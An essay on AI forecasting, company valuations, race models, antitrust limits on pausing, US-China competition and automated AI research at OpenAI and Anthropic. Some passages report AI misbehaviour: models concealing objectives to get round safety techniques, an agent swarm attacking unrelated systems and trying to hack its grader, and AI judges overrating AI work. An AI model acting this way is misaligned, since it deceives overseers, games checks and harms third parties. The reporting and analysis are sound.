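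People who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026. Most were members of the public, but 69 were economists, 52 were specialists from the AI industry or AI policy, and 38 had excellent forecasting records. The experts' disagreement about economic effects came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. So even fully accepting a company's prediction about capability would settle only the smaller part of that disagreement.

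### The hype critique

Some scholars think forecasters shouldn't treat these statements as predictions. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that talk of AGI mainly serves to attract money and influence policy. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but what he calls "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some vague future time, so nobody can check it now.

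In his account, AGI's vagueness helps its promoters. A product with one purpose, such as insulin, either works or visibly fails, but a technology that might do anything lets each investor imagine a different use and lets promoters change the promise after a setback. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies long before they make a profit, gain when expectations rise. He also argues that if people accept that AGI is inevitable and that its builders are protecting humanity, democratic regulation seems outdated.

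Many researchers share at least some of this scepticism. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Kristian Kersting, a German computer scientist, told Barfield that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". He thought their warnings also served to suggest that only they could be trusted with something so dangerous.

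Belsunces Gonçalves describes the incentives well, and the companies' habit of leaving AGI undefined fits his theory. But he studies what AGI's promoters say, which can't show whether they are wrong. Suppose he is completely right, and leaders would have a 90% chance of predicting AGI whether or not it was coming. Their predictions would be no evidence for or against AGI, so the forecaster's estimate would stay at 20%.

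Hype can also help make a prediction come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years. Chip companies began to plan around it, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Predictions of AGI may similarly attract the money and talent needed to build it, so a forecast isn't necessarily false just because it steers investment.

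The main reply to the critique is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI could do. The panel's Millennium Prize question covered the period to 2040, but OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* In the spring, the panel's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the best 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

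*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, contains a similar admission. Its author had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

### Whose predictions came true

The table compares well-known predictions whose dates have passed or whose outcomes are already fairly clear. The first three speakers ran AI companies.

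| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI probably smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Too early |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI can work as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Roughly right, perhaps some months late |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Too early for the industry as a whole |
| Metaculus, 2023: "weakly general" AI | January 2026 | Too early |
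| *AI 2027*, April 2025: pace of progress in 2025 | End of 2025 | Too fast |
| Cotra, early 2026: 24-hour time horizon | End of 2026 | Too cautious; about 40 hours by November |
| Expert panel, spring 2026: 3.4-hour horizon at 80% success | End of 2026 | Almost certainly too cautious |

The company leaders' errors all run in the same direction, as the hype critique would predict. But outsiders without a company to promote made the same kind of mistake. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* described a question with easier criteria than Metaculus's main one. In 2026, after the predicted date had passed, Metaculus's median forecast for the same question was September 2027. The criteria include unusual tests, such as learning an old video game, so part of the delay may be that nobody has run them all on one system.

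*AI 2027* is harder to score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. A critic at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the average relied mostly on test scores and data centres. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves estimated that the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted. The reply was that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit other misses. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by the middle of 2026, but this had apparently not happened by August.

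Seven predictions are too few to rank anyone, and people tend to remember the boldest ones. Accuracy seems to depend more on the kind of claim than on who makes it. Outside experts were too cautious about narrow abilities measurable within months, while both they and the companies expected broad abilities, such as being smarter than any person, too early. That makes sense, because companies test new models before the public sees them but can't yet test the models of 2030.

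A forecaster could weigh a company's statement by how likely the company would be to make it if it were true and if it were false. For a claim about what its next model will do, those probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.3, which would raise the forecaster's belief in the claim from 20% to 43%. For a predicted AGI date, they might be 0.9 and 0.8, which would raise belief from 20% to only 22%.

A better test is already under way, because in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the prediction precisely enough to check and put its chance of coming true at around 6%. Anthropic gave no probability. If it was 80% sure, a failed prediction would be 4.7 times as likely on Redwood's view as on Anthropic's, and a correct one would be about 13 times as likely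 on Anthropic's view as on Redwood's.

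## What the goals mean for competition

### Wages as a market

Employers spend far more on people than on software, so a company that sells finished work can claim a much larger market than one that sells programs. Suppose a law firm spends $600,000 a year on salaries for its ten paralegals and $20,000 on their software. A software company competes for the $20,000, while a company whose AI does the paralegals' work can also count the $600,000 in its market. In *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish* (Nolan, 2026), the investor Alex Brunicki describes the market for such products as "essentially the labor market for that work output".

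Anthropic's reported $30 trillion market estimate counts work in this way, and SpaceX claimed a similar $28.5 trillion. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, compares these claims with the $2.4 trillion that 191 listed American technology companies took in last year. Anthropic's figure is more than 12 times as large. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the claim "nonsense". In 2019, Uber similarly claimed a $6 trillion market by putting a value on all travel by private car and public transport.

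The critics are right about the size, but a more basic problem is that the method values the work at current wages, and the law firm gains nothing by switching to AI at the same price. If competition brings the price down to $60,000, the paralegals' work becomes a $60,000 market, and the firm and its clients keep the difference. Customers would have to order ten times as much work to restore the original figure. Brunicki also expected cheaper models, built on open-source systems for particular industries, to put pressure on Anthropic's share.

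### What the share prices require

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, works backwards from what investors paid. Funding rounds valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Peterson asks how much each company would have to earn to be worth that price:

1. Revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years, from about $24 billion a year for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic.
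2. The cash left after running costs, taxes and investment rises steadily from −10% of revenue to 25%.
3. Later cash counts for less. At a discount rate of 15% a year, $100 received in ten years is worth about $25 today.
4. After year ten, cash grows by 2% a year indefinitely.

Peterson then finds the growth rate at which all this cash, discounted to the present, adds up to the price. For OpenAI, revenue has to reach $1.32 trillion in year ten, which leaves $330 billion in cash. The cash from all later years is worth 330 × 1.02 / (0.15 − 0.02), or about $2.6 trillion, in year ten and $640 billion today. So three-quarters of OpenAI's value comes from cash it would generate more than ten years from now.

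| Discount rate | Cash margin by year ten | OpenAI's required revenue | Anthropic's required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion |

In the hardest of these cases, the two companies together would need $2.79 trillion a year, more than all 191 of Dina's technology companies earn now. In the easiest, they would need $733 billion. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year. It would have to grow almost sixfold in ten years to meet its share of the easiest target, which is fast but has happened before in technology. But valuations have since risen to $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which raises Peterson's combined requirement to between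 $1.41 trillion and $5.37 trillion a year.

These prices may make sense only if AI takes over people's work. In the hardest case, OpenAI and Anthropic would need almost twice what businesses outside China now spend on software, so much of the money would have to come from other budgets, the largest of which is wages. Ordinary subscriptions wouldn't be enough even in the easiest case. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business accounts would bring in only $52.8 billion a year. Most of the rest would have to come from programs and agents that use the models heavily.

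But heavy use of AI doesn't have to replace anyone. If 500 million office workers each had AI tools costing $5,580 a year, the total would be $2.79 trillion. An employer could justify that cost for someone paid $50,000 a year if the tools made the person about 11% more productive. The exercise shows that the companies must sell a great deal of valuable work, but not whether AI will help people do that work or replace them. It also can't show what investors believed, and they may have paid too much.

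### Competing with customers

A developer can also earn more by entering its customers' businesses. Peterson lists several early steps. OpenAI owns a stake in Thrive Holdings and a majority of the OpenAI Deployment Company, a services company. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licensing and payment by results for scientific uses, so that OpenAI might share in a drug's income instead of just charging for the model that helped design it.

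Suppose an accountancy firm charges a client $100 for a job and pays $10 of that for AI. A developer that opened its own accountancy firm could collect the whole $100, but it would need staff, insurance and clients. If its costs came to $85, its profit would be $15. Peterson describes this trade-off, in which the developer gets a larger share of the client's money but earns a thin margin. Accenture, a consultancy and one of the world's largest service businesses, has an annual cash flow of $10.9 billion, which is only about 3% of what OpenAI or Anthropic needs in the hardest case.

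Ownership also gives a developer a direct financial interest in job losses, because a company that owns an accountancy firm keeps the wages it saves, while one that sells the firm software gets paid whether or not the firm cuts staff. Customers may be reluctant to show their methods to a supplier that could become a rival. Some can leave, as the robot maker Figure did when it brought its AI development in-house because OpenAI's broad aims didn't match its own needs. Others can choose cheaper models. On the cloud company Vercel's platform, OpenAI's volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but its value at published prices grew by only about 15%.

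### What Anthropic tells investors

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company must achieve recursive self-improvement or lose to its rivals. Nolan quotes Anthropic on the risks of this plan, including that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" and that the company may lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude. Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

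If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, Anthropic is telling investors that it must pursue the method that makes its own safety hardest to check. The pressure comes from its commitments to buy computing, not from a lack of money. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but he puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Peterson cites a lower Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computing. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs customers who keep buying, and customers tend to want the best model.

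Anthropic sometimes gives up business. It refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates the company's willingness to pay for safety.

### A model of a race

The best-known formal account of how competition affects safety is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

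A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

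s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
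| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. Information also raises it, compared with complete ignorance, because a team that knows it is weak gambles and a leader that sees a close rival cuts corners. But once teams know their own skill, sharing that knowledge can reduce the risk if enmity is low. More teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own skill. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

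### How well the model fits 2026

The winner-takes-all assumption fits the market worst. Several companies sell leading models, and the lead changes. Mowshowitz describes a rough third quarter for Anthropic, when customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive, but he expected growth to pick up again. A company that can recover from second place has less reason to gamble than one that would lose everything by falling behind. Companies would have more reason to gamble if automated research made a lead permanent.

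The model also assumes that safety never helps a team win. Amodei disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When a responsible practice persuades recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Customers also want AI that doesn't delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay extra to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. The argument is therefore stronger for everyday reliability than for the worst risks.

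Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real company in fourth place can also lose control of its AI. Companies that are behind may also be the most reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players also reacted to their opponents' earlier choices. Players in a simple game aren't company boards, but the model also predicts that weak teams will act less safely when they know they are weak.

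A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), assumes that finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In its model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project as an assumption and set the strength of competition so that companies would choose to race at the assumed speed. The basic mechanism is more convincing: each company gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added risk.

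*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies would voluntarily slow down to the pace of safety research. A disaster would end both companies' profits, so both do better by slowing down if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is greater than the extra profit growth racing brings. For example, if their profits would grow 40% a year when racing and 25% when slowing down, the risk has to exceed about 15% a year. Because the companies are assumed to care only about their own profits, they could rationally accept a 10% yearly risk that the public would find appalling. Even when the risk is above the threshold, both may race if each expects the other to.

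Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a large lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information about progress is dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, while the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to each other's moves. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so the newer result, Fudenberg and Koh's, probably fits them better, at least until near the end of a race, when there is no time left to respond.

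### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is closer to AGI and to help it instead, which is one way to end a race. In the 2013 model, when nobody knows any team's skill and enmity is 1, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%. Keeping all five teams but halving the enmity lowers it to 60%. A believable promise to help a rival might therefore do more good by making the companies less hostile to each other than by removing one competitor.

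Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the safety-conscious project in OpenAI's promise, though OpenAI would decide whether it qualifies. To meet the Charter's typical trigger, the rival would now need a better-than-even chance of building AGI by December 2028. Forecasts by Amodei and the AI Futures Project would meet that condition. Metaculus's median of April 2030 would not, nor would the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, which are decades later. The rival must also get close to AGI before OpenAI does. As long as OpenAI considers itself level or ahead, it can say this condition hasn't been met, even if everyone agrees that AGI is a year away.

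So the trigger could arguably be met, but nobody outside OpenAI can show that it has been. OpenAI also left the details to "case-by-case agreements", and an agreement that one of two large competitors will stop competing is likely to raise antitrust concerns. To make the promise usable, OpenAI would have to name an independent judge and say which definition of AGI applies.

### Pacing the frontier

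Amodei had argued in January that slowing AI substantially was untenable, but in September he changed his mind about the pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

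His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Outside evaluators get access like that of employees at every leading company. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they can verify compliance.

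Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment research. He thought the extra time would have been of little use in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the danger. He didn't propose a halt, and in November he still called one "infeasible and undesirable". Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

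In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown can suit the leader because it gives rivals less chance to catch up. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limits, but not a reason to have none. A rule that caps the most advanced models would restrict the leader first.

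The plan's weakness is that the only step Anthropic has taken alone, bringing in outside evaluators, doesn't slow development. Evaluators may catch unsafe practices, and they make rivals' progress more visible, which helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But each company still gains as much from moving fast. Gan makes the same criticism of the voluntary commitments that the leading companies gave the White House in September. Gan also calculates that when one company holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, which supports Anthropic's call for a rule that covers every company.

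### Antitrust law

American law makes it hard for companies to write such a rule themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is this kind of agreement. A company that stops on its own runs little legal risk, because there is no agreement. The risk is greatest if the companies sign a pact, and somewhat lower if each hires the same auditor to test models and decide when development must stop.

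Companies need firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating to make a pause work, but Felstead points out that these also make it look illegal, because they prove that an agreement exists. A good motive may not protect the companies. In the 1970s a society of engineers argued that bidding on price would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence as an attack on the Sherman Act itself.

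A court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is so large and would fall mostly on outsiders. Few company lawyers would want to test this in court, since losing could mean paying triple damages. In June the Anthropic Institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but its lawyers might have to advise against signing such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses forms of cooperation that carry less legal risk, such as joint safety tests and shared information, although even these may attract scrutiny.

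The cleanest solution is a law that requires companies to stop at certain danger levels, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead doubted that Congress would pass one soon and suggested that the antitrust authorities issue guidance in the meantime. He was right not to want a general antitrust exemption, because three companies allowed to decide jointly when to release new models could also use that power to keep prices high.

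### The United States and China

The usual argument against slowing down is that an American rule wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, says it is essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of China's government, which could use AI for repression and to change the balance of power. It describes one possible 2028 in which America has a commanding lead and another in which, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* summarises it, authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. Anthropic considers advanced chips the critical bottleneck and wants to defend America's advantage in them.

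That advantage is large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In November, Epoch estimated that this site, one of China's largest, had only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap in new chips is wider. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and gets almost three times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia a lead of roughly 200 times. By 2028, Epoch expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 and the ratio of computing per gigabyte to rise to nine, which would reduce the lead to about 100 times.

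AI progress doesn't depend only on chips, as DeepSeek showed with its cheap model in 2025, and Chinese companies can learn from published research. But with a compute gap this large, an American slowdown of a year or so would be unlikely to give China the lead, so the compute figures support slowing down more than they support racing.

Amodei wants both pacing and a longer lead. He wrote in September that restrictions on China could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The 2013 model gives this position some support. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, because at that level the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to cut corners to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6.

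But the measures that lengthen the lead may also increase enmity. If the lead grows to 0.4 while enmity rises to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5. There are signs of such a reaction. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an industry observer who called Amodei's argument hostile and contradictory, since he also wants China's cooperation. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of holding its views on China like a religious faith and ignoring contrary evidence.

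In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu expects AI to match his specialist work within a year. He keeps building it because other companies would anyway, leaving him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He particularly doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Anthropic says much the same about the Chinese government, so each side can cite the other as a reason to hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race would leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. A lead over China also wouldn't stop American companies from racing one another.

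## The goal of automating AI research and its risks

AI companies want to automate their own research more than any other office work. This research suits the technology unusually well because much of it is programming, researchers can try a new training method on a small model and measure the result, and the companies already employ the people who judge the work. A company can also let agents work on its own code without first persuading a hospital or a court to trust them, so it avoids most of the delays that slow adoption elsewhere.

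The larger attraction is that better AI would help build better AI. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety problems, published a report on this in 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes the companies' expectation that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". OpenAI gives more public-spirited reasons. It hopes automated research will make advanced AI cheaper, help solve alignment and produce defences against dangerous AI.

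### How the feedback would work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. Engineering is easier to check, and agents have taken over much more of it than of research. They have also become good at reproducing other people's research. On one benchmark, AI systems reproduced results about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later.

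In recursive self-improvement, a model does the AI research needed to build its successor, the successor does it better for the next model, and so on. Better models speed up the research, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last because researchers find the easy ones first. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose a company needs 12 months to build its next generation of AI, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation also takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the time per generation shrinks by a fifth each time, from 12 months to 9.6, then 7.7, then 6.1. The total never passes five years, however many generations there are. Infinitely many generations can't happen in five years, so the assumptions must fail at some point, but a great deal could happen first. If each generation instead takes 1.8 times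 as much work as the one before, the time grows from 12 months to 14.4 and then 17.3, so progress would slow down even if AI did all the research.

A shortage of computing power could also slow progress, since even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for chips to run an experiment. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with all of the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of its current computing power would probably make less progress than it does today.

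### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman set OpenAI's dates of September 2026 for a research "intern" and March 2028 for an automated researcher. He called both "plausible" at the time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. That wording is closer to a forecast than a promise, but OpenAI has since treated both dates as goals.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined this as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and graded the result.

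By that definition, OpenAI probably met its goal on time. METR's tests that autumn put the best models' time horizon at about a working week. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, but the definition doesn't require an intern to work without help, and human interns need help too. Because the definition also sets no minimum success rate, it is hard to say what would have counted as missing the goal.

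The 2028 goal has the same problem. The goal has also become easier to meet. Altman and Pachocki earlier spoke of a fully autonomous researcher, but OpenAI now describes one that works "under human supervision". OpenAI could still make the goal meaningful by publishing, well before March 2028, which tasks the system must do, how often it must succeed and who outside the company will judge it.

### How much of the work AI does

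Anthropic's figures come mostly from *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute. The paper rates research tasks on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. In over 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborates", which means it does large pieces of a task under close human direction.

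| Measure | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code | Share of code added to its codebase that Claude wrote | – | Over 90% (November 2026) |
| Anthropic: "AI leads" | Share of research and development that AI does nearly end to end, with human approval | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI: agent-workdays | Agents' running time, in eight-hour days, for each day of human work | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 (November) |
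| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks | Share that agents complete without human help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: four-to-eight-hour tasks | Share that agents complete without human help | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

In roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's research and development, Claude does large parts of the work under close human direction. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26% figure, and AI judges have overrated AI's work in other tests, so the exact share is uncertain, though the growth since February is probably real.

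The code figure is the least informative. A researcher may spend a morning deciding what to test, then have Claude write the program in a minute. In July, METR (2026) noted Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had led its staff to add eight times as many lines of code, but found it hard to infer research productivity from code output. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion, also argues that research speeds up less than coding does. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it, including for ideas they would once have dropped.

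OpenAI's agent-workdays measure effort, so an agent that runs for eight hours and fails counts as much as one that succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, and warns that it doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

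The success rates are more useful, although an AI agent used as a classifier helps produce them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's November post, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Agents also seem to have replaced some human help. OpenAI reported in September that fewer researchers were coming to the sessions that several teams held to help with technical problems, and that one team had ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

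### Whether research is getting faster

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

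Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's scores may have understated its earlier models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but was much less sure how much of it AI had caused.

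Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rivals. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central point. One reason to trust it is that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The investigation also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two. It thought the true figure was probably lower, but that an overall speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but it hid how close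 Anthropic was to a threshold it had set itself.

That threshold is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reaches it when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic didn't adequately support its case in an earlier report, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

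### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose each of these triples every year, so that their product grows ninefold. Doubling the progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year. Computing power would still only triple, so efficiency would have to grow 27-fold. Researchers would therefore have to triple efficiency three times in the period they used to need to triple it once.

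Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. A simple formula for this is:

pace of discovery = labour^a × experiment computing^(1 − a)

With the same computing, tripling the pace of progress takes 3^(1/a) times as much labour, where a is the weight given to labour. Cotra gives labour and computing about equal weight, so a is 0.5. She estimates that staff would need to work four to nine times as fast, and by now perhaps ten times, because quicker progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the spring, Anthropic gave a much higher estimate, that doubling its progress would take about ten times the roughly fourfold speed-up it was then seeing. Redwood Research disagreed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

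| Weight of labour (a) | Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Similar estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | Redwood Research, about 5 |
| 0.5 | 9 times | Cotra, 4 to 9 at first |
| 0.3 | 39 times | Anthropic in the spring, about 40 |

These forecasters didn't necessarily use this formula, but it shows how much depends on whether people or chips limit research. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their current speed-up at about 12 times, which fits her estimate. But METR has found in other surveys that people are poor judges of their own speed.

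Cotra adds that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which assumes that the gains keep outpacing the growing difficulty of research. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, and much could change in a year at this pace. Her extrapolation is a good reason to prepare for fast progress, but it is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

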